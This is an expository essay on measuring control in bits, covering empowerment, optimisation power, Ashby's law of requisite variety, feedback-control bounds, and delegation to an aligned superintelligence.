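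Comparisons with other flows of information are easier to make but mostly misleading. Unlike the human rates of 10 or 50 bits per second, the figures for these flows aren't limited to differences that matter for a task. Lingam and colleagues cite internet traffic of 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second for 2017, about a thousand times benwr's total. Their estimate for signals between microbes is about 10²⁴ bits per second, trillions of times benwr's total, but nobody would conclude that microbes have that much more control over the world than people do. By Zheng and Meister's figure for sensory input, 400 people take in 400 gigabits per second.

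Even for a named activity, the rate alone may not be very informative. Fajzel and colleagues find that the average person spends about one minute a day dealing with waste. At 10 bits per second, that comes to at most 56 megabits per second for the whole world, less than many home internet connections. This low rate doesn't show that waste handling lacks bandwidth, because someone would first have to work out how many different decisions the work requires.

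### New choices and the effects of old ones

benwr's figure is a flow. It covers the choices that living people are making now and leaves out the choices, made earlier, that still have effects. Each country at some point settled which side of the road to drive on, a matter of one bit. Today's drivers add almost nothing to it, because a driver who keeps to the correct side is perfectly predictable, yet the old choice still fixes the position of every car. A canal dug two centuries ago still carries water to the same fields, and a pension law moves money every month until someone repeals it.

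One could also try to measure this stock in bits. A flow of 400 gigabits per second comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ bits in a year, if nothing is repeated or lost. Scientific American's *How Much Information Can Earth Hold?* cites an estimate by Martin Hilbert and Priscilla López that people had stored 2 × 10²¹ bits in texts, pictures and videos by 2007. Producing that much would take about 160 years at benwr's rate of 400 gigabits per second, and about 800 years at 80 gigabits per second.

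The comparison is weak, though. Nobody chose most of the bits in a video, which record whatever happened to be in front of the camera. The estimate also leaves out the information in manufactured objects such as cars and shoes, as the article points out. Size is also a poor measure of effect, since a short statute takes up less storage than a holiday photograph but can govern what the police of a whole country do.

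How much a person can bring about in one second depends heavily on this stock. A finance minister who leaves office talks and types as fast as before, but the treasury no longer acts on her instructions. Humanity's total could likewise stay at 400 gigabits per second while people gained or lost control over the laws and machines around them. Keeping that control may take very few bits. Most people alive today had no part in writing the older laws they live under, but they still control such a law if they can repeal it. A one-bit vote is enough to repeal it, provided officials respect the result.

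## Two ways to measure steering in bits

benwr's total of 400 gigabits per second limits how much information people's actions carry. It leaves out what those actions achieve. Two older measures, also in bits, start from results. Empowerment depends on how many different results an agent could reliably bring about. Optimisation power depends on how unlikely a result as good as the one achieved would otherwise have been.

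### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), were looking for a single motive that would suit any animal or robot. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, as a companion paper by the same researchers points out, and each of these brings more options. Empowerment puts a number on options:

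E = max I(A;S′), taken over all probability distributions for A

A is the sequence of actions the agent takes over a fixed number of steps, and S′ is what its sensors register at the end. To calculate E, an analyst needs a list of the possible action sequences and the probability of each final sensor reading given each sequence. E is a channel capacity, so it doesn't depend on the agent's habits or wishes. For example, a prisoner whose cell door is unlocked has the same empowerment whether he walks out or never tries the door.

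An agent on an endless square grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. Two steps give 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences, or 4.64 bits if all are equally likely. But many of them end in the same cell. Going left and then right is equivalent to staying put twice, and going up and then left is equivalent to going left and then up. The agent can reach only 13 cells, so if its sensor registers its position, its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

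Taking the maximum makes a difference even here. An agent that picks among the 25 sequences at random ends up back at the start five times in 25, but at the cell two steps to the left only once, so its position carries 3.54 bits about its actions. It would get the maximum of 3.70 bits by choosing one route to each cell and using the 13 routes equally often.

In a narrow corridor, the agent can only go left, go right or stay. Two steps allow nine sequences of moves, but these lead to only five different cells, or 2.32 bits. The walls matter more as time passes. After ten steps, the agent on the open grid can be in any of 221 cells (7.79 bits), while the agent in the corridor can be in any of 21 (4.39 bits).

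Empowerment is therefore a total for a given number of steps, whereas benwr's measure is a rate. On the open grid, the agent chooses among five actions at each step, which is up to 23 bits of choice over ten steps, but its final position reflects only 7.79 of those bits. An empowerment figure means little without the number of steps or length of time it covers.

Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose the floor is slippery, and one time in ten the agent lands at random in one of the four cells it wasn't aiming for. Its one-step empowerment on the open grid falls from 2.32 bits to 1.65, slightly more than three reliable options would give. If it slips half the time, its empowerment falls to 0.32 bits. If it is equally likely to land in any of the five cells whatever it does, its empowerment is zero, even though it still has five moves.

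When actions have noisy results, an analyst can't measure empowerment just by counting the reachable results. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by using all actions equally often and then repeatedly shifts weight towards those whose results differ most from the overall mix. Suppose a red button always turns on a red light, a blue button always turns on a blue one, and a grey button turns on one or the other at random. If the agent presses all three equally often, the light gives 0.67 bits of information about which button was pressed. Each round of the algorithm halves the weight of the grey button relative to the others. The figure rises to 0.80, then to 0.89, and approaches one bit as the grey button's weight approaches zero. The grey button adds nothing to the agent's empowerment because the agent can't predict which light it will turn on.

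### Sensors, time horizons and the cost of computing

Empowerment counts only differences that the agent's own sensors register, and Klyubin and colleagues show the effect of this by putting a box on the grid. Without the box, an agent with five steps can reach 61 cells from any starting point, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because different routes to the same cell leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but can't sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that can't move slightly lowers empowerment nearby, to 5.86 bits at the lowest, because it blocks some routes.

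Klyubin and colleagues deliberately restrict empowerment to effects that reach the agent's sensors. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that a person can make a particular neuron fire. If the person never perceives any effect of this, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to their empowerment. This restriction is often sensible for measuring human control, since people can hardly steer something they never observe. But it doesn't work for results that outlast the agent. A woman who writes a will can't observe what happens to her house after her death, but the will is one of her more reliable ways of controlling it.

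The time horizon matters just as much. A medical student and a hospital porter have much the same options over the next minute, but not over the next ten years. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a 100-cell maze. Over one step, only the adjacent walls count, so an agent in a tiny closed room can score the same as one in an open field. Over five steps, an agent can reach 46 cells from the best-placed cell and 11 from the worst. If the agent had enough steps to reach all 100 cells from anywhere, every starting point would score 6.64 bits, and empowerment would no longer distinguish better places from worse ones. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful for any situation to limit their options. Starting points also stop differing in score if the sensor keeps a record of every past action, because each sequence of actions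 then counts as a separate result.

An exact calculation has to check every action sequence, and with five actions the number of sequences grows fivefold with each step. There are 3,125 sequences for five steps, nearly 10 million for ten and about 95 trillion for twenty, even though the agent can reach only 841 cells in twenty steps. To keep this manageable, most calculations also assume that the agent fixes its whole sequence in advance, which can understate what it could do if it adjusted its actions along the way.

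For worlds without noise, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, take a shortcut by trying a random sample of sequences and counting the different results. This works best when random sequences reach all the results about equally often. In one of their test cases, 91% of sequences lead to one result and 1% to each of nine others. By their formula, 100 tries will find about 6.7 of the ten results on average, which gives an estimate of roughly 2.7 bits when the true value is 3.3. The shortfall would be far larger for people, because almost no random sequence of human movements bakes a loaf or files a tax return.

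### Optimisation power

Empowerment leaves out what the agent wants. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that depends on it. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, and some way of counting or weighting them. Then

OP = −log₂ (share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a hotel has eight rooms and a guest gets her second favourite. Two of the eight rooms, or one quarter, are at least as good as hers, so her optimisation power is 2 bits. Her favourite would have scored 3 bits and her least favourite zero. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. At 20 bits, that share is one in 1,048,576.

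If the hotel assigned rooms at random, Shannon's measure would give every room 3 bits, because all would be equally surprising. Optimisation power gives different rooms different scores because it takes the guest's preferences into account. But like Shannon's measure, it ignores how much is at stake. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the two positions are equally likely to begin with, setting it correctly scores only one bit.

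The score also doesn't separate skill from luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million gets 23 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several versions of the measure, therefore also scores an action by averaging over the outcomes it might lead to. Buying a ticket then scores about two millionths of a bit. But even this version gives some credit for doing nothing. If the hotel guest takes whatever room she draws, her average score is 1.09 bits.

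It is also hard to know what the agent wanted. Any particular string of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion. If an analyst decides afterwards that somebody wanted exactly the string that came up, that person is credited with 30 bits of steering without any evidence that they steered. Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer the agent's preferences and the rest to test them. The assumption that there is an agent with goals has to improve predictions enough to outweigh the complexity it adds. An analyst can test this for someone who books hotels every month, but hardly for someone who acts once.

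One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked how the measure differs from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. This overlap was a problem for Yudkowsky because he was trying to define intelligence, and he replied that he didn't equate intelligence with optimisation power in a single area. The overlap is an advantage for a measure of control, because wealth and power help people get what they want.

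### Counting outcomes and choosing a default

As with the thermostat, the number of bits depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. A resident's favourite of the 16 settings scores 4 bits, but 1.58 bits if the analyst distinguishes only three equally weighted levels of comfort.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent doesn't act or takes some standard action. A score of two bits then means that an outcome at least as good had a one in four chance under the default. This makes the number easier to interpret, but someone has to choose the default.

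Suppose a surgeon saves a patient who had a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving without the operation. Compared with no operation, she scores 10 bits. But if she had been ill, a colleague with a 90% success rate would have operated, and compared with that default she scores 0.15 bits. Both numbers are correct, the first as a measure of what surgery did for the patient and the second as a measure of what this particular surgeon added. If a good outcome has zero probability under the default, anyone who achieves it has infinite optimisation power.

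An easy action can also get a high score. Tapping one's favourite song in a catalogue of a million takes a second and scores about 20 bits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two adjacent buttons, one that gives the person who presses it the best possible world and one that gives them a taco. The buttons are equally hard to press, but the scores are vastly different. The commenter adds that the default should reflect the surroundings, since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and calls finding that default "the entire problem, basically".

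Difficult tasks can score lower than trivial ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared two ways of filling a file with 10 million binary digits. A few lines of code can fill it with alternating ones and zeros, which scores 9,999,999 bits because only two of the possible files qualify. Writing a file that plays as a pleasant song is much harder but scores lower, because far more files would qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating file would be harder to find for someone who tried files at random and learned only whether each one passed.

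He accepts that people are impressed by something else, which depends on what solutions are obvious to humans. He also notes that Deep Blue, the chess computer, had to optimise each game separately, whereas its programmers did their work once. Counting both the programmers' work and every game would count some of the achievement twice.

### Attempts at a better measure

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Achieving the second-best of three outcomes should perhaps score more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is nearly as bad as the worst. Several proposals therefore use utilities, which are numbers that express how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so a sound measure shouldn't change when they do.

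One version in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* measures utility relative to the worst outcome, then takes the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and are equally likely by default. The best one supplies two thirds of the total, so achieving it scores 0.58 bits. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the score to 1.58 bits, although nothing about the situation has changed. (The post claims that such an outcome can push the score arbitrarily low, but its definition doesn't give that result.) This version also fails on Yudkowsky's switch, which has only two outcomes. The good one supplies all the utility above the worst, so saving the world scores zero.

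In another version, John Wentworth showed how to turn a utility function into a probability distribution so that maximizing expected utility (the average utility weighted by probability) is the same as minimizing the length of a description in bits. According to the post, the extra bits are just the extra utility relabeled as bits. Doubling all the utilities doubles the bits, so the number of bits is as arbitrary as the unit of utility.

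Three months later, the same writers listed what they would want from a measure based on utilities:

- It changes smoothly with the probabilities and utilities.
- It stays the same if someone rescales the utilities or shifts them all by a constant.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- The score of an action with uncertain results is the average of the scores of those results, just as entropy is an average over possible messages.
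- The measure is "interesting and not weird", so it offers some insight that expected utility doesn't and isn't sensitive to irrelevant things such as an impossible catastrophe.

They proved that a measure meets every condition but the last only if it is expected utility itself, with zero set at the default and some rule for choosing the unit. Those conditions are consistent, but they leave little room for an interesting measure. The writers call this moderately strong evidence, because an unusually clever choice of unit might still produce something new.

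Yudkowsky's original measure doesn't change when utilities are rescaled, and it can be averaged over outcomes, but it fails the other formal conditions. Suppose again that three outcomes are equally likely by default, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. Another gives even chances of the best and the worst, for an expected utility of 2. The safe action is better, but it scores lower, at 0.58 bits against 0.79 for the gamble.

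The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition. He would measure optimisation as the smallest change to the default probabilities that would raise expected utility as much as the agent did. An agent that disturbs the world more than it needs to gets no credit for the excess. This measure meets the remaining formal conditions, but it no longer scores single outcomes, so an action's score can't be built up from them. As written, the formula also gives an infinite score to anyone who makes the best outcome certain when the default left it in doubt, even if they only turn on a perfectly reliable lamp.

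### The idle traveller and the dam operator

A woman with a free rail pass can reach any of 1,024 towns by this evening, counting her own, but spends the day at home. Her empowerment over the day is 10 bits, because she could reliably have ended up in any of the towns. If she ranks her own town in the middle of the list, her optimisation power is 1 bit, measured against a default of ending up in a random town.

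A dam operator upstream of one of those towns works through a stormy night, opening and closing the gates as the water rises, and the town stays dry. If nobody had touched the gates, it would have stayed dry on only one such night in 1,024, so his optimisation power is 10 bits. If the only result that counts is whether the town floods, his empowerment is 1 bit, because he could have either kept the town dry or let it flood.

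The two measures would have been equal if the traveller had gone to her favourite town, which scores 10 bits. She had 10 bits available and used one. In a world without noise, empowerment is the highest optimisation power an agent could achieve if the default is an even draw from the results the agent can reach. The operator's optimisation power can exceed his empowerment because his default is a bad night's weather and not a random choice between flood and safety.

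Each measure also misses something. If the traveller lost her rail pass while she slept, her empowerment would collapse, but her optimisation power for the day would remain 1 bit. Someone worried about people losing options would therefore want to measure empowerment. If the operator had fallen asleep and the rain had happened to stop, the outcome would still score 10 bits and his empowerment would still be 1 bit. Only the version that scores actions would change, giving him about 0.01 bits for sleeping.

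### What they would report for humanity

If everyone alive acted as one agent, their empowerment would measure the range of futures that some combination of their actions could reliably produce. It can't exceed the information that the actions carry, which at benwr's rate comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ bits over a year. It would be lower in practice, because many combinations of actions lead to much the same future, just as many routes on the grid lead to the same cell. Because empowerment counts the futures people could produce, whether or not they do, it would be the same if all 8 billion people chose to stay in bed all year, and it would include futures in which they start wars.

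The data requirements are enormous. Someone would have to choose which instruments count as humanity's sensors (thermometers, satellites and censuses, for example) and then predict their readings for every possible combination of human actions, including those nobody has tried. Salge and colleagues assume that the agent in their grid worlds already has an exact model of what its actions do. That assumption is realistic in a small domain. A timetable shows which towns a traveller can reach, and engineers can model how a river responds to a dam. No such model exists for a national economy or for the world as a whole.

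Measuring optimisation power requires a default and a ranking of outcomes, but not a list of everything people could have done. People disagree about the ranking. Even one person's ranking of daily results doesn't determine how good a whole week was, because it doesn't show whether one excellent day makes up for two poor ones. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) raises this problem for any process that runs over time. Scoring the worst state 0, the next 1 and so on would make it possible to add up results, but the post calls this "an unjustified hack".

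The default is at least as hard to choose. If the default is an Earth on which people move their limbs at random, almost any functioning city is extremely unlikely, so even a badly run society would score an enormous number of bits. If the default is that things carry on as they did last year, a society scores almost no bits for keeping its hospitals running.

The measure is more practical for single achievements. Nearly everyone prefers a world without smallpox, so the optimisation power of eradicating it depends only on the chance that the disease would have disappeared without vaccination. If that chance was one in a million, eradication scores 20 bits. This score measures how unlikely eradication was without vaccination, while benwr's rate measures how many different things people could have been doing, so eradication isn't a small achievement just because humanity emits 20 bits in 50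 trillionths of a second at that rate.

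## How much control a small amount of information can buy

A dam operator who can't tell how high the river is will sooner or later open the gates at the wrong time. Engineers and physicists have proved several limits of this kind on what a controller can achieve with the information it receives. Other results show that a few bits, or a single press of a button, can cause an enormous change. The two kinds of result are compatible because they concern different quantities.

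### Disturbances and replies

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), described regulation as a game. A disturbance makes the first move, a regulator replies, and a table gives the outcome for each pair of moves. Ashby assumes that no single reply leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. Take nine disturbances and three possible replies. The regulator may be able to steer three of the disturbances to one outcome by answering each differently. For the fourth it has to reuse a reply, and that produces a new outcome. At least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes therefore remain, however well the regulator plays. In logarithms,

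V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(replies)

where V, the variety, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby condensed to "only variety can destroy variety". One of his examples is a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and light. If all the negatives are to come out alike, the camera needs at least twenty settings.

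Having the settings isn't enough, because the photographer also has to pick the right one. Ashby gives a second version of the law for this, in terms of entropy. With D for the disturbance, R for the reply and E for the outcome, it amounts to

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

A photographer who chooses settings at random may use many different ones, but they carry no information about the subjects, so they don't make the pictures vary any less. A regulator can't reduce the variety of outcomes by more than its capacity as a communication channel.

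Some of Ashby's exercises apply this to people. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second, which comes to 6.3 bits per second. Since that is normally enough to keep a ship safe, the gusts, shoals and other traffic that threaten it shouldn't normally require more. A general in another exercise is less fortunate. He faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers can bring him only 576,000 bits a day between them, about 6% of what he would need to counter every move. Even with perfect intelligence he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. (Ashby's assumed speed of dictation, 500 bits a minute, is 8.3 bits per second, close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister give for human behaviour.)

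The general still has hope, because real disturbances are usually less varied than they look. If the enemy divisions can move only along three roads, most of the ten million bits describe manoeuvres that will never happen. Ashby thought that if a regulator can't increase his capacity and won't lower his standards, his only hope is to find such regularities.

Passive buffering also removes some variety without any action by the controller. A house with thick walls stays at a fairly even temperature through a changeable day, whatever its owner does. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn subtract a term for this buffering, and Ashby's own general version of the law contains a similar one. Heylighen and Joslyn use their term to reject a stronger claim, often quoted as Ashby's law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as its surroundings. Their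 counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poison in a complex environment.

### What an observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd's bound covers the same ground from the side of the system. Let X be the state of a system and C the state of the controller. Then

ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(without feedback) + I(X;C)

where ΔH is the amount by which the controller lowers the system's entropy. Without feedback, the controller acts blind.

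The woman at the foot of the staircase reaches this limit exactly. Pressing without looking removes none of the uncertainty about the lamp, but looking first gives her one bit of information, which lets her remove one bit of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also work out what happens when the observation is unreliable. Suppose she wants the lamp on and relies on a sensor that is wrong one time in ten. Its reading carries 0.53 bits of information about the lamp, and if she follows it, the lamp ends up on nine times in ten. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so she has removed 0.53 bits, exactly as many as she received.

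She won't always do so well, because the bound is only an upper limit on how much information can help. If the lamp starts out on nine times in ten, the same sensor gives her 0.21 bits of information, but she gains no control from it. When the sensor reads "on", she leaves the switch alone, as she would have done anyway. When it reads "off", the lamp is just as likely to be on as off, because the sensor wrongly reports a lit lamp as off as often as it correctly reports a dark one, so pressing the switch is no better than leaving it alone.

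The first term on the right also needs care, because one bit of observation can improve on the best blind action by more than one bit. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. One lever tips boxes 1 and 2 into a tray, another tips boxes 3 and 4 into the same tray, and a person may pull only one. If she pulls either lever blind, the ball lands in the tray half the time, and the uncertainty about its position falls from 2 bits to 1.5. If she first learns which pair of boxes holds the ball, which takes one bit of observation, she can pull the right lever and remove both bits of uncertainty, 1.5 bits more than she removes by pulling blind.

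The bound still holds because Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper defines the blind term as the best reduction from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. If the ball were already known to be in box 1 or box 2, the first lever would remove one bit without a further look, so the blind term is one bit. Adding the one bit gained from the observation gives a bound of two bits. They define the term this way because an observation narrows the possibilities, and a particular action may work far better on the narrower set than on the original one.

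Information doesn't limit the blind term at all. Twenty toys scattered at random among 16 spots on a floor hold 80 bits of uncertainty about where they are. A parent who sweeps everything into one box removes all 80 with her eyes shut. Touchette and Lloyd prove that a blind controller can always do its best with one fixed action, so the parent may do this every evening without fail, and her behaviour will then have zero entropy. (In physics the entropy has to go somewhere, and here it ends up in her and the surroundings.)

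When a controller acts repeatedly, the total control it gains depends on how much new information each observation adds. In *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, Cao and Feito (2012) describe their result that only new information lowers a system's entropy, so reading an unchanged gauge a second time doesn't help.

They also review calculations for a device that pushes microscopic particles in one direction by switching a force field on and off at the right moments. A perfect measurement gives the controller one bit per step. The extra speed the device can gain from information is at most proportional to the square root of the number of bits, while the extra power is at most proportional to the number itself. With a hundredth of a bit per step, the limit on extra speed is a tenth of what it would be with a full bit, and the limit on extra power is a hundredth. How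 much the information helps therefore depends on whether we measure speed or power, even with the same device and sensor.

### Keeping up with an error that grows

In some systems, any deviation from the state people want grows on its own, and the larger it gets, the faster it grows. Control engineers know how much information it takes to contain this in the simplest cases. Suppose the deviation doubles every second, and a controller can locate it only to within a range of 8 centimetres. A second later, that range has grown to 16 centimetres. One bit from a sensor shows which half of the range contains the deviation, which brings the uncertainty back to 8 centimetres, and the controller then moves that half back to the centre. One bit per second only keeps the uncertainty from growing, so any outside disturbance adds to the error permanently. Recovering from the disturbance takes more than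 one bit per second.

The data-rate theorem generalizes this to every linear system, meaning one in which twice the deviation leads to twice the effect. If parts of the deviation multiply by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on at each step, a controller can stabilize the system only if it receives

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step

with the sum taken over the factors larger than one. A system with growth factors of 2, 4 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step, and the last part dies away by itself. No cleverness in the coding or the control law gets around this. Tatikonda and Mitter proved a version for disturbances of limited size, and Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, studied random disturbances, which may occasionally be arbitrarily large.

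The same reasoning applies to a stick balanced on a fingertip. The physics of a falling rod implies that the tilt of a uniform one-metre stick doubles about 5.5 times per second. The stick can fall forwards or sideways, so keeping it upright takes at least 11 bits per second. A 30-centimetre ruler takes at least 20 bits per second and is much harder to balance, although the delay in human reactions also contributes to that difficulty. Zheng and Meister's figure for aimed arm movements is about 11 bits per second.

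A sufficient average data rate doesn't help if the information fails to arrive in time. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) analyses links whose quality varies at random, such as wireless connections. When the deviation doubles at each step without correction, each lost message quadruples the squared deviation. If a quarter or more of the messages are lost, the average squared deviation grows without limit, even if each message that arrives describes the system perfectly.

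These results are about linear systems, and most of what people want to control isn't linear. In *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it inside a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, whereas the same formula covers all three for a linear system. Nobody can use the growth factors of a banking crisis to calculate how many bits per second the central bank needs. The theorem does show that containing small deviations can take little information if they grow slowly. For example, containing a deviation that doubles every week takes just over one bit a week.

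### A password worth a million bits

These limits might suggest that an agent observing one more bit about its surroundings can carry out at most one more bit of optimisation, as John Wentworth conjectured.

His "optimisation" is a different quantity from Yudkowsky's optimisation power. An agent is given a randomly chosen goal, observes something about the world, and then acts. The bits of optimisation are the most that the outcome could reveal about the goal, over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. The measure is close to empowerment, except that the agent may observe the world before it acts. The staircase lamp fits the conjecture exactly, since one bit of observation takes the agent from zero bits of optimisation to one.

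Wentworth then found that the conjecture is false. His counterexample is a channel that can carry a million-bit message but is protected by a random 50-bit password. The agent sends a guess at the password together with its message. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and zero if it is wrong. Without observing the password, the agent guesses right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. If it observes the password, it gets all million bits through, so 50 bits of observation add nearly a million bits of optimisation.

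Each of those fifty bits adds more control than the one before. An agent that knows the first 30 has to guess the other 20. Its chance of guessing right is about one in a million, so about one bit gets through on average. An agent that knows 49 is right half the time and gets half a million bits through on average. The last bit adds the other half million. Wentworth took this to suggest that a bit of observation can roughly double the bits of optimisation, though that can't be the exact rule, since the lamp went from zero to one.

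Wentworth's password example doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's bound, which concerns how much uncertainty an agent removes from a system. In the example the outcome is zero if nobody gets in, so there is no uncertainty to remove. The million bits measure the range of outcomes the agent can choose between once it has the password. If the right password instead wiped a million random bits from a disk, the agent would remove a million bits of uncertainty after observing only fifty. The bound would still hold, because its blind term covers every starting point, including one in which the password is already known. As with the levers and the boxes, the observation lets the agent use a powerful action.

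The password example is also consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the message is part of the agent's action and so the agent supplies the million bits itself. A person composing the message at 10 bits per second would need almost 28 hours. However much an agent observes, the outcome can't reflect more information about its goals than its actions carry.

| Result | Information received | What it limits |
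|---|---|---|
| Requisite variety | About disturbances | How far a regulator can narrow the range of outcomes |
| Touchette and Lloyd's bound | About the system's state | Entropy removed beyond the best blind action from any starting point |
| Data-rate theorem | Bits per step from sensor to controller | Which growing deviations the controller can contain |
| Data-processing inequality | None needed | How much of an agent's choice an outcome can reflect |
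| Wentworth's conjecture (false) | About the surroundings | Would have limited the extra range of outcomes an agent can select |

A cash machine is an everyday lock. A four-digit bank code holds 13.3 bits, and a thief who has the card and the code can empty an account that took its owner years to fill. The code gives the thief this control only because the owner earned the money, a bank set up a machine that pays out to anyone with the card and the right digits, and the thief knows what a cash machine is. Someone who found the four digits on a scrap of paper without knowing what they were for would have the same 13.3 bits but couldn't use them.

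### One press of a button

Soares objected to the estimate of 400 gigabits per second, and benwr accepted the objection. In his example, a person presses a button that starts an aligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people that pursues what she wants. Pressing the button conveys at most one bit of information. The system then works for her without limit, and may bring the world much closer to her wishes than she could have by acting for a lifetime.

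That refutes benwr's first step, in which a binary choice can at best halve the set of possible worlds. The two options of a choice can lead to sets of different sizes. The parent's choice between sweeping up the toys and leaving them is binary, but sweeping leaves only one arrangement out of 2⁸⁰. Similarly, pressing the button for a machine that steers hard towards one outcome leaves a very small set of worlds.

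Again, the optimisation power of pressing the button depends on the default. It is one bit if the default is a coin toss over whether to press, but perhaps thousands of bits if the default is a world in which nobody built the machine. Most of that larger score belongs to whoever built it.

Delegation, having another agent or a machine choose and carry out actions on one's behalf, worked this way long before anyone thought of superintelligence. Ashby considered a laboratory water bath that must be kept at a steady temperature. Each minute a draught may cool it, sunshine may warm it, or someone may put in a cold flask, and each disturbance requires a different response. Over 400 minutes there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of disturbances, so a person controlling the bath by hand has to supply up to 634 bits of information through her responses. If she builds a regulator instead, she only has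 to choose one of three responses for each of the three disturbances. That makes 27 possible designs, or 4.75 bits, and the regulator can then run for as long as she likes.

The regulator gets the other bits from the bath, by sensing each disturbance and converting it into the right response. It therefore satisfies the law of requisite variety with information that never passes through its designer. Ashby adds a controller who sets the target. If the regulator is perfect, the outcome is whatever target the controller sets, regardless of the disturbances. In one exercise, the controller wants to determine the outcome at 20 bits per second, while disturbances would make it vary at 2 bits per second if the regulator did nothing. The regulator then needs at least 20 bits per second from the controller and at least 2 about the disturbances. A better regulator can counter all the disturbances without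 the controller's help, but it still needs at least 20 bits per second from the controller to set the outcome.

Ashby wrote that, by the law of requisite variety, Hitler's control over Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more", though people commonly call it total. He admitted that the claim still had to be tested. It is plausible for the disturbances that Hitler countered himself, but officials and soldiers countered others on his behalf, using information he never saw. The variety of his orders limited how many different things he could make them do, but not how thoroughly they did what he wanted.

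The part of benwr's estimate that survives Soares's objection is a limit of the same kind. The world can't carry more information about people's deliberate actions than those actions contain, with or without a superintelligence in between. If a person can only choose whether to press a button, the world can depend on her choice in at most two distinguishable ways. If the superintelligence then asks her questions, her answers count as further actions. An hour of answers at 10 bits per second contains at most 36,000 bits, and the superintelligence could produce a different future for each of the 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers.

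Ashby pointed out that even a vast selection is quick if each step halves the remaining possibilities. His example was finding one particular atom in the universe. On the common estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms, this takes about 266 yes-or-no answers, which a person could give in 27 seconds at 10 bits per second. So in practice, people with a capable enough delegate are unlikely to run out of bits for choosing among the outcomes they have thought of.

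This limit does not apply to how good the outcome is for people. An infant with devoted parents does very well while making hardly any deliberate choices. The woman at the button is in a similar position, except that she controls whether the machine starts. What follows may suit her in every detail, even though she chose none of them.

### What the delegate has to know

In Soares's example, the machine is aligned from the start, so it already has the information about what the person wants and gets none of it from the button press. In real delegation, the delegate has to get that information from some source.

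Ashby described selection as something several parties can share. A husband decides that the family's new car must cost less than £1,000, and his wife chooses among the cars that remain. If she can't decide between the last two, she may toss a coin. Their contributions must add up to the whole selection. For example, picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so after selections of two bits and three bits, another 0.7 bits must come from someone or something.

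Another of his exercises, about the design of a penny stamp, shows how unequal the shares can be. Specifying the stamp as 15,000 dots, each with one of ten possible intensities, takes about 50,000 bits. The Queen picks it from three submitted designs, which takes only 1.6 bits. The artists and the printing process supply the rest. Whether she likes the stamp depends partly on her choice, but far more on whether the artists knew her taste.

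A delegate that knows its client well needs much less instruction. Suppose a house has 100 yes-or-no features, and the architect guesses the client's wish for each one correctly nine times in ten, independently of the others. Describing her wishes from scratch may take 100 bits, but given what the architect knows, only 47 bits are missing. A plan based on his guesses will typically contain about ten mistakes. Pointing out which ten takes 44 bits, which the client could convey in under five seconds at 10 bits per second. If she says nothing, the chance that all 100 features are as she wants is about 1 in 38,000.

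A delegate can also learn from what people have written, bought and chosen before. Much of this information comes from earlier human actions, so the client doesn't have to do anything new to supply it. The delegate can also learn from reactions people didn't choose to convey, such as a wince at the colour of a wall, and from what it knows about other people, as long as the client resembles them. If these sources don't determine the whole selection, something else determines the rest, such as the habits of whoever built the delegate, or chance.

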